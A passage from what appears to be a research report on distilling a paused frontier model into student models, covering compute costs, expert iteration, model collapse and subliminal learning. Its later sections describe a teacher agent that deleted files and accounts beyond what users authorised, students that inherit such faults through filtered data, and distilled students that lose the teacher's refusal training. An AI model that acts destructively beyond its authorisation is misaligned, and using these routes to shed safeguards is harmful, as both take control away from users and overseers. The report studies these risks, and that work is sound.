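| Fine-tuning on teacher-written text | 55.0% | 55.6% | Not reported |
| The same, then RL | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

Distillation gave a better result than reinforcement learning (RL) with a tenth of the GPU time. Its lead was smaller on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where it scored two points higher than RL. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) finds that developers justify distillation by its token-by-token feedback.

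Thinking Machines Lab also tried distillation with a single prompt, a calculus problem. The student wrote 5,120 answers over 20 training steps, and the teacher scored every token. The student ended up roughly matching the teacher on AIME. RL on one problem often just makes a model memorise the answer, but the teacher's scores reflect how the teacher would reason at every point, which is apparently enough to improve the student's work on other problems.

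### When a teacher is worth its price

Models learn to reason late in training. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) studied distillation at an earlier stage, pretraining, where the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities over ordinary text. Several model families, including Google's Gemma, had already benefited from this kind of training, but one study had found that it produced worse models than ordinary pretraining.

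The researchers, most of them at Apple, trained teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion weights, using up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. They varied the size of each model and the amount of data separately. Then they measured loss on text the models had not trained on, where a lower loss means better predictions. For ordinary training, the loss follows a regular pattern:

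L(N, D) = E + (A / Nᵅ + B / Dᵝ)ᵞ

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The other letters are positive constants that researchers estimate from many training runs. Adding weights or data reduces the loss, but each further addition reduces it by less.

A student's loss depends on its own size, how many tokens it trains on, and the teacher's loss. The teacher's size and amount of training data matter only because they determine its loss. If two teachers predict text equally well, they produce equally good students, even if one took far more compute to train.

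Distillation gets a student to a given level sooner than ordinary training, but only up to an amount of compute that rises with the student's size. Given enough data and compute, ordinary training does as well. The advantage also depends on the teacher already existing or having some use beyond training one student. Otherwise, ordinary training is the better choice.

The teacher's existence matters so much because training it is usually the largest cost. Suppose the teacher has 100 billion weights and trained on 10 trillion tokens, and the student has 10 billion weights and will train on 2 trillion. The standard estimates give:

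| Step | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| Running the teacher over the student's text | 4 × 10²³ |
| Training the student | 1.2 × 10²³ |

A developer starting without a teacher would need about 6.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than nine-tenths of it to train the teacher. It could get a much better student by using all that compute to train the student directly. If the teacher already exists, the total falls to 5.2 × 10²³ FLOP, or 8% as much. Running the teacher still takes over three times as much compute as training the student, and the same 5.2 × 10²³ FLOP would cover 8.7 trillion tokens of ordinary training.

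Busbridge and colleagues find that distillation is worth the compute when the teacher already exists or will teach several students. A paused frontier model meets the first condition, because the compute to train it has already been used, and it can meet the second. So a developer that would not have trained the model just to teach one student may still have good reason to use it as a teacher. The pause may also free some of the chips needed to run it, if the developer had reserved them for the training it stopped.

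These calculations probably understate the appeal of distillation in post-training, where a student needs billions of tokens rather than trillions. But the largest model in the Apple study was far smaller than a frontier model, and loss on web text is only loosely related to skill at mathematics or hacking. The study is better evidence of how the compute requirements compare than of how capable a student of a paused frontier model would be.

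### When a stronger teacher makes a worse student

The best available model may not be the best teacher. When Busbridge and colleagues gave a student of fixed size better and better teachers, the student improved at first, then stopped improving, and eventually got worse. Researchers call this the capacity gap, and earlier work on distillation had also found it.

The student's predictions moved further from the teacher's as the teacher improved. A strong teacher makes distinctions that a small student cannot reproduce, and past some point trying to match them hurts the student more than it helps. The researchers describe this as a gap in learning capacity, which covers both what a model could represent with ideal weights and how well training can find those weights. A teacher can therefore be too strong for a student even if the two are the same size.

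Thinking Machines Lab also found that a smaller teacher worked slightly better in its reasoning experiment. It had planned to use a Qwen model with 32 billion weights but switched to a model with 8 billion. It still counted the teacher's compute at the larger model's size, so its estimate of the savings is conservative. The smaller teacher was also closer to the student in size and design, so this isn't a clean test of the capacity gap.

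A developer with a paused model can work around the capacity gap. It could use an earlier, weaker version of the model to teach a small student, or train a medium-sized student first and use that to teach the small one. It could also choose a larger student. The gap is likely to be smallest for students nearly as large as the paused model, and those students might also come closest to its abilities.

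### Cyber skills from harmless work

Mathematics scores are weak evidence about the skills that led OpenAI to restrict its models in 2026. In November of that year, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* described an internal study of how cyber skills pass to a student model. The study was about what an outsider could gain from seeing the reasoning of OpenAI's models.

Each training run started from the same pretrained student. In the baseline condition, the student learned from the teacher's final responses, summaries of its reasoning and its interactions with tools, all of which users can normally see. OpenAI then tested how much more cyber capability the student gained when it had the exact reasoning traces. The examples involved coding and defensive security work, according to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026). Such work is harmless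 in itself but requires skills that an attacker can also use, such as finding weaknesses in software.

Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that students with the exact traces generally did better on cyber benchmarks after fine-tuning. OpenAI then gave the students some additional RL, and the advantage persisted at higher inference budgets, where a student could write more tokens for each task. The report doesn't give the size of the advantage or say whether it shrank or disappeared at lower budgets.

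It does give figures for how well OpenAI hides its models' reasoning. In automated tests, attackers trying to recover the model's reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning from the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. These figures don't measure how much a student model learns from the reasoning.

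The study's result is also harder to interpret because the baseline students learned from the teacher too, so the comparison measures only what the exact traces add. A small gain could mean that the traces don't matter much, or that the visible outputs had already passed on most of the skill. Distinguishing between these explanations would require scores for the teacher and for a student trained without one.

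OpenAI ran the study internally and has a commercial reason to keep its traces hidden, but the finding is plausible because it agrees with what other developers have found in mathematics. Its implications for a pause differ somewhat from those OpenAI draws. Better protection against extraction limits what outsiders can get, but a developer training on its own paused model has every trace, and the study suggests that training on them would make its student models better at cyber tasks.

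If defensive work teaches offensive skills, a developer could raise a student model's cyber capability without intending to, even if it used the paused model only for ordinary coding and security tasks.

### Limits on what passes over

Early attempts at distillation from chatbots gave much weaker results. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers. The students learned to sound like ChatGPT, and human raters thought their answers were about as good as ChatGPT's. But they hardly improved on tests of knowledge, coding and problem-solving, except on tasks similar to their training examples. The paper concluded that improving base models would be more useful than imitation.

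Since then, base models have become much stronger, and developers have started training students on long, checked reasoning traces. The later successes don't contradict the earlier finding, because they depend on the better base models that Gudibande and colleagues called for.

R1 shows how much the base model contributes. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, its base model was pretrained on a large amount of mathematics, code and worked reasoning, and could already propose plausible solutions before RL began. RL then selected and strengthened the solutions that worked. Some web pages in the pretraining data contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from them indirectly, although DeepSeek says it did not add such text on purpose. A student of R1 also starts from a base model trained on trillions of tokens, and the cost of fine-tuning does not include that pretraining.

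Thinking Machines Lab says that what a model learns in pretraining is very difficult to distill, unlike the strategies it learns from RL. Distilling a paused model could therefore be a quick way to teach reasoning to a good base model, but not to make the base model itself. This may not limit a frontier developer much, because it probably has other base models and could train more if the pause covered only RL.

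Factual knowledge is harder to pass on by scoring a student's answers. If the student has never met a fact, it will almost never write it, and the teacher gets no chance to reward it. The lab ran into this when it trained a Qwen model to answer questions about internal company documents. The results show what each kind of training contributed:

| Training | Questions about the documents | Following instructions |
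|---|---|---|
| Original model | 18% | 85% |
| Fine-tuning on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Fine-tuning on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The mixed version, then on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

The model learned the knowledge mainly from the documents, and learning it damaged the model's ability to follow instructions. On-policy distillation, with the original model as the teacher, restored most of that ability. A developer could use a paused model in the same way to restore abilities that a newer model lost during other training. To pass on facts, the developer would do better to have the paused model write them out and fine-tune the newer model on the text.

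Gains can also be narrow. VibeThinker-3B, a 2026 model with only 3 billion weights, scores 94.3% on AIME 2026, which the largest models could not have done two years earlier. But Raschka points out in *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training* that it scores 70.2% on GPQA-Diamond, where several larger models exceed 80%, and that its developers did not train it to use tools or work as a programming agent. Its training combined several kinds of RL with self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs. The developers did not test every step separately, so it is unknown how much of the result came from distillation.

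Many claims about what a teacher has contributed have the same problem. *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026) reports that a model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash improved at financial reasoning, but that a version trained by self-distillation, without a stronger teacher, reached the same score. The stronger teacher therefore gave no measurable benefit in that test. A student of a paused model might also improve for reasons that have little to do with the paused model, and only a comparison like this would show it.

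Transfer from teacher to student is least well measured for long tasks that use tools. R1 could not use a search engine or a calculator, and DeepSeek did little RL on software engineering because the tests took too long to run, so R1's students are poor evidence of how well agent skills transfer. OpenAI's cyber study tests abilities closer to those that worried the company, but it compares two kinds of training data rather than a student with its teacher. Errors compound over long tasks, so the results from mathematics may overstate how well a paused agent could teach another.

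## Whether a student can become better than its teacher

A student trained to imitate its teacher's ordinary answers usually ends up somewhat below the teacher, so this kind of distillation only spreads a capability the developer already has. But the developer can also have the paused model use much more computation than usual on each problem, keep only the attempts that succeed, and train the student on those. The student may then solve in one attempt problems that the teacher solved only occasionally, and the developer can use it as the teacher for another round. Capability could then keep advancing while the original model stayed paused.

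### Generate, check and retrain

The procedure is a loop with four steps:

1. The teacher makes many attempts at each problem, or searches through possible solutions, using far more inference than an ordinary answer would take.
2. A checker picks out the attempts that succeeded. It might be a program that compares the final answer with a known one, or that runs code against a set of tests.
3. The student trains on the successful attempts and learns to produce such solutions directly.
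4. The student becomes the teacher, and the developer repeats the process, often with harder problems.

The checker adds information the teacher lacked about which of its attempts were right. The paused model only has to run inference, and only in the first round. The newest student writes the attempts in later rounds, so the loop could continue even if the developer switched off the paused model.

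Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, called this expert iteration and tested it on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The expert was a search program that ran 10,000 simulations before each move. The apprentice was a neural network that chose a move without looking ahead. They trained the apprentice on the expert's moves until it played about as well as the expert, winning 87 of 162 games against it. Then they used the apprentice to guide the search program towards promising moves. The guided program beat the original in 97% of games, whereas a version of the original with twice as many simulations beat it in only 56%.

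In each round, the expert's strength limits how good the new apprentice can become. The next round starts with a better expert, so the limit rises. Whether a student is "better than its teacher" depends on how much inference each gets. A student can easily beat a teacher that answers once and still lose badly to the same teacher when it runs 10,000 simulations.

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero is the best-known success of this method. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes how it began with random moves and learned only from games against itself. Before each move it ran 1,600 simulations, which usually led to a much better move than the network would have chosen alone. Training then adjusted the network to match the search results and to predict the winner. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes the program as becoming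 "its own teacher". After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100–0 against the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players.

A larger version, trained for 40 days, reached a rating of 5,185 with search but only 3,055 with its network alone. On this scale, a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. Even after 29 million games, the network had learned only part of what the search could do, and the final program still needed a lot of inference to play at its best.

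Go suits the loop unusually well. The rules determine the winner of every game, and the program can play as many games as the hardware allows. Since it plays against itself, every game has a winning side to learn from, at any skill level. The search also gives a bonus to moves it has rarely tried, so it can discover good moves that the network would hardly ever choose. A language model working on a fixed set of mathematics problems can also have its answers checked, but it may fail every attempt at a problem and learn nothing from that problem.

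### The loop in language models

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the loop to GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights. They showed the model a few examples of step-by-step reasoning and had it write reasoning and an answer for thousands of questions. They kept the responses with correct answers, fine-tuned the model on them, and used the improved model to write the next set. Each round started from the original GPT-J, which reduced the risk of overfitting.

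The model stopped improving when it could no longer solve any new problems, because failed attempts gave it nothing to train on. To fix this, the researchers gave the model the correct answer as a hint and asked for reasoning that led to it. They then removed the hint from the training example, so that it looked as if the model had worked out the answer unaided. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the final model scored 72.5%, about 36 points more than GPT-J had scored with a few examples in its prompt. A fine-tuned model 30 times larger scored 73.0%.

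Later versions usually sample several attempts at each question and discard the wrong ones, which is called rejection sampling. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) groups these methods with STaR because they all build training data by sampling and checking. The RL that developers now use for reasoning models is closely related, since RL with an automatic checker repeats roughly the same process in very short rounds. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the central ideas of this RL to STaR and other early work.

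The gains in accuracy can come with worse calibration, meaning that a model's confidence becomes a poorer guide to whether it is right. *EpiCaR* (2026) reports that this often happens with STaR-style training. Worse calibration could matter if the model later helps to check its own work.

### Sixteen attempts at a thousand problems

Suppose a paused model gets 20% of its attempts right. The developer has it make 16 attempts at each of 1,000 problems, and the checker never makes a mistake. If every attempt has a 20% chance of success, whatever happened on the others, the share of problems with at least one correct answer is:

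1 − (1 − 0.2)¹⁶ = 1 − 0.028 = 97.2%

The teacher would solve about 200 of the 1,000 problems if it answered each one once, but over repeated attempts it has produced correct solutions to about 972. A student that learned all of these solutions perfectly, and could do equally well on similar problems, would go from solving 20% of problems on its first attempt to solving 97%.

This calculation is too generous because it assumes that all the problems are equally hard for the teacher. In practice, a model that has failed at a problem 15 times will probably fail again, because the same gap in its knowledge or the same bad habit affects every attempt. The table shows a more uneven set of problems with the same average:

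| Problems | Success per attempt | Problems with a correct answer in 16 attempts | Correct answers in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 100 | 1,440 |
| 200 | 50% | 200 | 1,600 |
| 200 | 5% | 112 | 160 |
| 500 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| **1,000** | **20% on average** | **412** | **3,200** |

Now only 41% of the problems yield a usable answer. Any unevenness in difficulty lowers the figure, because extra attempts are wasted on easy problems and don't help with impossible ones. With 256 attempts, the teacher would solve nearly all the problems in the 5% group, but the total solved would never exceed 500.

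About 95% of the correct answers are for problems that the teacher solves at least half the time, so a student trained on all of them would get little practice on hard problems. A developer can correct for this by keeping only one or two answers per problem.

An imperfect checker makes the training data worse. If it accepts 5% of wrong answers, 640 of them get into the data, including 400 on problems that the teacher can never solve. The student would see only wrong solutions to those problems.

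### New abilities or more reliable ones

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training lets a model solve problems it could not solve before. They usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. A model that can find the right answer, but not reliably, can have a low pass@1 and a high pass@256.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared RL-trained models with the models they started from. The RL models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems within 128 attempts than its RL-trained version. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. The researchers read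 the starting model's solutions to 25 school mathematics problems that it rarely got right, and found at least one sound line of reasoning for 24 of the problems. They concluded that current RL mostly makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce, while distillation from a stronger teacher can add new ones.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a more recent RL run with the same pattern. Pass@1 rose by 2.1 points, but pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%.

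*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) makes a more detailed comparison, covering 20 RL models whose starting models had already learned to write long reasoning. Where the starting models often ran out of tokens before answering, 82% of the change came from whether a model finished in time. With enough tokens, the gain came mainly from being right more often. Solving problems that the starting model had got wrong in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang also examined 144 physics problems that only the RL model had solved, and just 3.5% of these successes held up under further sampling or a close reading. The main physics set excluded problems that another model never solved, which limits how many new successes could appear, but a check on unfiltered problems addressed this.

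Other researchers have had more success in extending what a model can solve. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, start from a simple property of common RL methods, which score each attempt relative to the others at the same problem:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (σ + ε)

Here rᵢ is 1 if attempt i is right and 0 if it is wrong, r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of these values across the group, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If every attempt at a problem fails, as with the 500 impossible problems in the table, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

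To fix this, they fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond its limit, then continued with RL, and repeated the process three times. Averaged over five models, this raised pass@256 by 9.8 points, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points. *Learning from Less* (2026) also cites Wen and colleagues, who found that RL does expand reasoning ability when measured by whether both the reasoning and the answer are correct.

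Cai and colleagues' result suggests that a little help at the right point can make further RL much more productive. A paused model could write a few dozen solutions to get a student past the problems where it is stuck, and RL could then improve the student further. However, their experiment doesn't show a student overtaking its teacher.

Greater reliability can be an important advance even if a model learns nothing new. A model that gets each step of a ten-step task right 80% of the time completes the whole task about 11% of the time. At 95% per step, it completes the task about 60% of the time. An agent that works unsupervised for hours would benefit a lot from such a change. Reliability matters less to someone who can easily make many attempts and see at once which one worked, such as an attacker testing exploits on a private copy of some software. For that attacker, the unreliable paused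 model may already be almost as useful as its more reliable student.

### Model collapse and the role of real data

If models keep training on the outputs of other models, quality may fall. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call this model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. Rare things disappear first. In the earlier example, the teacher continues "He parked the …" with "carrot" 0.03% of the time. If it writes 1,000 completions, there is roughly a 74% chance that none contains "carrot". A student trained only on completions without the word would have no reason to give it even that small probability. If that student never writes "carrot", the next student cannot learn it from the first student's outputs. Over many generations, these losses combine with other training errors, and the outputs become less varied and less like the original data.

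Researchers repeatedly fine-tuned a model with 125 million weights, each time on text generated by the previous generation. The models still learned part of the task, but their predictions got worse. By the fifth generation, a passage that began with church architecture had changed subject to something translated into more than 100 languages. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, the models degraded only slightly.

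Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argued that the usual experiments were unrealistic because each generation's text replaced the previous data. They trained small language models on a collection of children's stories. The models' predictions on unseen text got steadily worse when new synthetic stories replaced the old ones, but stayed as good or improved when the new stories were added to the existing collection. Earlier work had shown that a simple linear model's error keeps growing if data are replaced, and the researchers proved that it stays below a fixed limit if data accumulate. For images, the error still rose slowly even when the original data were kept.

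GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories in that experiment, so a fixed set of text from much stronger models, rather than human writing, kept the small models stable. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) supports this with a theoretical result that a model can train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing if the data come from stable sources. A paused model is a stable source because its weights don't change. A developer that went back to it for data in each round would run less risk of collapse than one that relied only on the latest student.

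The developer can also use a checker to select good synthetic data, which Shumailov and colleagues and Gerstgrasser and colleagues did not do in their experiments. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) argues that this kind of selection can prevent collapse. According to *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025), whether an imperfect checker helps depends on its biases, how strictly it selects, and how much data it can select from.

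Researchers disagree about model collapse partly because they define it differently. *Position* (2025) finds eight definitions in the research, some of them in conflict, and argues that people have turned a complicated question into an oversimplified threat. Still, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites experiments in which repeated training on purely synthetic data brought diminishing and eventually negative returns. The fall in pass@k after RL may be a milder form of the same problem, since the model loses its less common answers in both cases. A frontier developer has plenty of original text and good ways to check answers in some subjects, so collapse is more likely to slow its progress than to ruin its models.

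### Students that have beaten their teachers

The clearest examples are models that improve on earlier versions of themselves. STaR is one, and *LoOPSD* (2026) describes another, which doesn't rely on checking answers. Its teacher is the same model as the student but runs some layers more than once, so it does more computation for each token. The student learns to match the teacher's probabilities without the extra computation. On logic problems, a student with 4 billion weights gained more after three rounds than after one. The teacher, using its extra computation, was still more accurate, just as the search program in Hex sets a limit for each new apprentice.

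Evidence that a student has overtaken a separate frontier model is weaker, but it concerns a more worrying skill. A White House memorandum of April 2026 claimed that models distilled without authorisation don't match the full performance of the originals. Lebovic (2026) disputed this in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, using results from ten cybersecurity scenarios. In each scenario, a model had to find and exploit a real weakness that was not public. One of these weaknesses allowed an account takeover at a major American bank. The Chinese model GLM 5.1 did better than its alleged teacher, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. So did Qwen 3.6 Plus, another alleged student of Opus. The newer American models Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did better than GLM 5.1.

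These results come from one person's private tests, and the distillation is only alleged. Even if GLM 5.1 did learn from Opus, its developer also had its own base model, data and RL, any of which could explain why it did better. This makes it hard to judge how much distillation contributed. But a developer with a paused model could also combine distillation with these other resources, and the student might exceed its teacher even if distillation provided only part of the improvement.

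Users can also check a model's outputs. In *What I learned this week*, a set of rough notes, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes how a company with a coding product built on someone else's model could train a better one. A customer may go back and forth with the product ten times or more before accepting the code. The company can then use RL to train its own model to produce code like the accepted version on the first try. The accepted code includes the customer's corrections, so it is a better training target than the original model's first attempt. Patel gives no results. A developer could collect the same kind of data from its own employees while they used a model internally.

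### Subjects with and without a checker

The loop is most reliable in mathematics with known answers and in programming, where a computer can run the code. It also suits proofs written in a formal language, because a proof checker can examine every step. Much of hacking is similarly easy to check, since an exploit either gives access to the system or doesn't. The cyber skills that led OpenAI to restrict Astra are therefore among those a developer could most plausibly improve this way, although building realistic targets takes work and running long attacks many times is expensive.

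A correct final answer doesn't guarantee good reasoning, even in these subjects. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) finds that a model rewarded only for its answers may write reasoning that doesn't clearly support those answers or has little effect on them. This is a serious weakness when people want the reasoning itself, as in a proof written in ordinary language.

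For work such as choosing a research direction or planning a business strategy, there may be no quick way to tell a good attempt from a bad one. A developer can have a model, perhaps the paused model itself, grade the attempts. This can help if the model recognises good work more reliably than it produces it, but the student learns whatever the grader rewards, including bad work that the grader mistakes for good. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* reports that models revising their own text often stop improving after a few rounds, and that faulty self-assessment can reinforce wrong beliefs.

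Skills learned where checking is easy may carry over to other subjects. The 20 models that Yang examined had trained on competition mathematics, most with little or no physics during RL. For 16 of them, the starting model already finished nearly all its physics answers within the token limit. All 16 became more reliable at physics, by about three points on average. But these physics problems also have definite answers, so the result is only weak evidence that the loop would improve a model's judgement about which research to pursue.

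## Whether the faults that caused the pause pass to the student

A developer may pause a model because it has a dangerous skill, because it deceives people, or because it does things nobody authorised. Distillation is meant to pass on skills, so a student trained on the paused model's work in a subject will probably gain some of its ability in that subject. The obvious way to avoid passing on deception or unauthorised behaviour is to train the student only on outputs that show no sign of either. Experiments since 2025 suggest that this precaution can fail, even when the outputs are only numbers.

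### Subliminal learning

Alex Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Their paper later appeared in *Nature*. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the main experiment in four steps:

1. They gave the teacher a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation) telling it, for example, that it loved owls and thought about them all the time.
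2. The teacher continued lists of random numbers between 0 and 999.
3. A filter rejected every response that contained anything but correctly formatted numbers, and the researchers kept 10,000 of the 30,000 responses.
4. They fine-tuned a copy of the same model, without the system prompt, on those responses and asked it for its favourite animal.

A control student was trained on numbers from a teacher with no special instructions. Cloud and colleagues had found the effect with computer code and reasoning traces as well as numbers, and for misalignment as well as favourite animals.

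The size of the effect varies widely between traits and models. In the reproduction, a Qwen student whose teacher favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. But Qwen students named elephants, dogs and tigers less often after training on numbers from teachers that favoured them, and another model, Ministral, hardly changed. Inspecting the data would not have revealed the bias, since a simple classifier trained to separate a biased teacher's numbers from the control's scored 0.53, where guessing scores 0.5.

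### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also gave a theoretical explanation for students that start from the same weights as their teacher. It applies to a teacher that acquired its trait by fine-tuning, which also produces the effect. Let d be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. On any prompt, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd, where J is a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. In the simplest case, training reduces the squared difference between the outputs, and the first step changes the student's weights by

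Δ = η Jᵀ J d

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

d · Δ = η ‖J d‖² ≥ 0

A squared length cannot be negative, so to a first approximation the step never moves the student away from the teacher's change and usually moves it closer. This is true for any prompt, including a list of numbers. If the student starts from different weights, J describes a different network, and the step could move the student away from the teacher's change. The argument also covers only one small step, as *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) notes, while real training takes many.

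Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, examined what the student learns. A steering vector is a list of values that changes a model's behaviour when added to its activations. The researchers found that an instruction to love cats acts on the teacher much like a steering vector, and that fine-tuning on the numbers the teacher writes gives the student a similar vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it was writing the numbers, students hardly picked up the trait. They argue that traits don't pass between different models because each model represents concepts differently.

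### Students with a different base model

In the original experiments, the effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. If that were a general rule, a developer could avoid the problem by choosing another base model for the student. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that it is not. They trained many small students on number sequences and counted how many ended up with a stronger preference for the teacher's animal than any control student:

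| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

Using a different base model from the teacher's gave the student a lot of protection when it trained only on numbers, but much less in on-policy distillation on ordinary text. There, a fondness for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and in 13 of the 30 the student picked up more of it from the other model than from a biased copy of its own base model.

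The teacher's probabilities partly explain the transfer. They still favoured the word "bear" even though the text never mentioned bears, as with the missing 3s in Hinton and colleagues' experiment. When Tang and colleagues excluded animal names from the loss, the transfer fell sharply, and it almost vanished between two models of different sizes. This risk mainly concerns the developer that paused the model, since outsiders rarely get these probabilities.

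The effect may also depend on how researchers fine-tune. Most use LoRA, which keeps a model's weights fixed and trains a small add-on. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect appeared at some add-on sizes but not others, and disappeared when they trained all the model's weights. Tang and colleagues did find the effect when training all the weights, though in a model with only 160 million.

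Nief and colleagues also found that the system prompt made a great difference. One student, trained with a prompt that called it ChatGPT, mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers when tested with the same prompt, but in only 1% with Qwen's default prompt. They conclude that subliminal learning is too fragile to transmit behaviour dependably. But this fragility also makes it harder for a developer to check a student, because a test with the wrong prompt could miss the trait completely.

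### From favourite animals to harmful habits

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested a fault closer to a reason for a pause. They fine-tuned Llama models to give harmful responses about medicine or sport, then used them as teachers on harmless prompts covering many subjects. Another model filtered out any misaligned responses the teachers wrote. The students started from the same well-behaved model as the teachers, which gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time in the final test. The teachers did so 83.3% of the time, and the students fell in between:

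| Training method | Students taught on many subjects | Students taught on mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's text | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Matching the teacher's probabilities on its own text | 71.5% | 31.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |

Students taught on mathematics picked up much less of the fault, even with six times as many examples, but they were still misaligned about four times as often as the original model. Filtering didn't solve the problem in on-policy distillation either, since a student ended up about as misaligned even when the researchers removed all its misaligned answers before training it on the rest.

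*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, 2026) describes the experiment closest to GPT-6.1 Astra's fault, which was going beyond what its users had authorised. Dang, Xie and Younis trained a Llama agent to delete files and accounts, then had it plan 400 safe tasks, such as listing directories. A filter discarded every plan containing a word like "delete", "remove" or "clean". Students trained on the remaining plans chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, compared with 1.2% for the original model. When the students could act on simulated files and accounts, 33.9% of their attempts irreversibly destroyed something, compared with 6.4% for the original model.

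Distillation in general, rather than the teacher's habit, caused part of the increase in the first test. When agents could investigate before acting, that general effect disappeared but the effect of the habit remained. Results varied widely between training runs, from 8.8% to 59.8% in the first test, but the average rose for every pairing of teacher and student, including a Qwen student with a Llama teacher. The filter discarded between 39% and 84% of the biased teachers' plans but almost none of the control teachers'. A developer that discards that much of a teacher's work on safe tasks has reason to distrust the rest.

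*Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) trained students on still more ordinary data, correct answers to science and mathematics questions. Three versions of a Qwen teacher answered the same questions: the unmodified model, one made more willing to risk harming people in pursuit of a goal, and one made less willing. The students, which had other base models, were then tested as managers who had to choose between their goal and people's safety. Students based on IBM's Granite model avoided harm in 28% of scenarios after learning from the harm-accepting teacher, 45% after the unmodified one and 52% after the harm-avoiding one. Teachers based on a Mistral model had a weaker effect, and hardly any on Granite.

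Cleaning the data helped only partly. At about 2% of positions, the two modified teachers would have chosen different tokens, often ordinary words or formatting. Leaving those positions out of training narrowed the gap between their students by 59% for Granite and 29% for a Qwen student. Having another model rewrite the answers didn't remove the gap. Further training on preferred and rejected answers made the students more careful, but those taught by the harm-accepting teacher were still less careful than those taught by the unmodified teacher.

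In all three experiments, the researchers deliberately gave the teacher its fault by training it on a narrow set of examples. A fault that emerges during a frontier model's reinforcement learning might pass to the student more or less easily. The experiments also provide little evidence about deception. Askin and colleagues counted untruthful answers as misaligned, but a teacher that gives bad medical advice would not necessarily hide its intentions from its developer.

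### Skills without the safeguards

Distillation can also fail to pass on the teacher's safeguards. Developers train frontier models to refuse dangerous requests, but a dataset of solved coding problems contains no refusals. The Frontier Model Forum warns that models distilled for coding keep strong abilities while learning little, if any, of their teachers' safety training, though it gives no data. Filters and monitors are usually separate systems that run alongside a model, so training a student on the model's outputs doesn't copy them.

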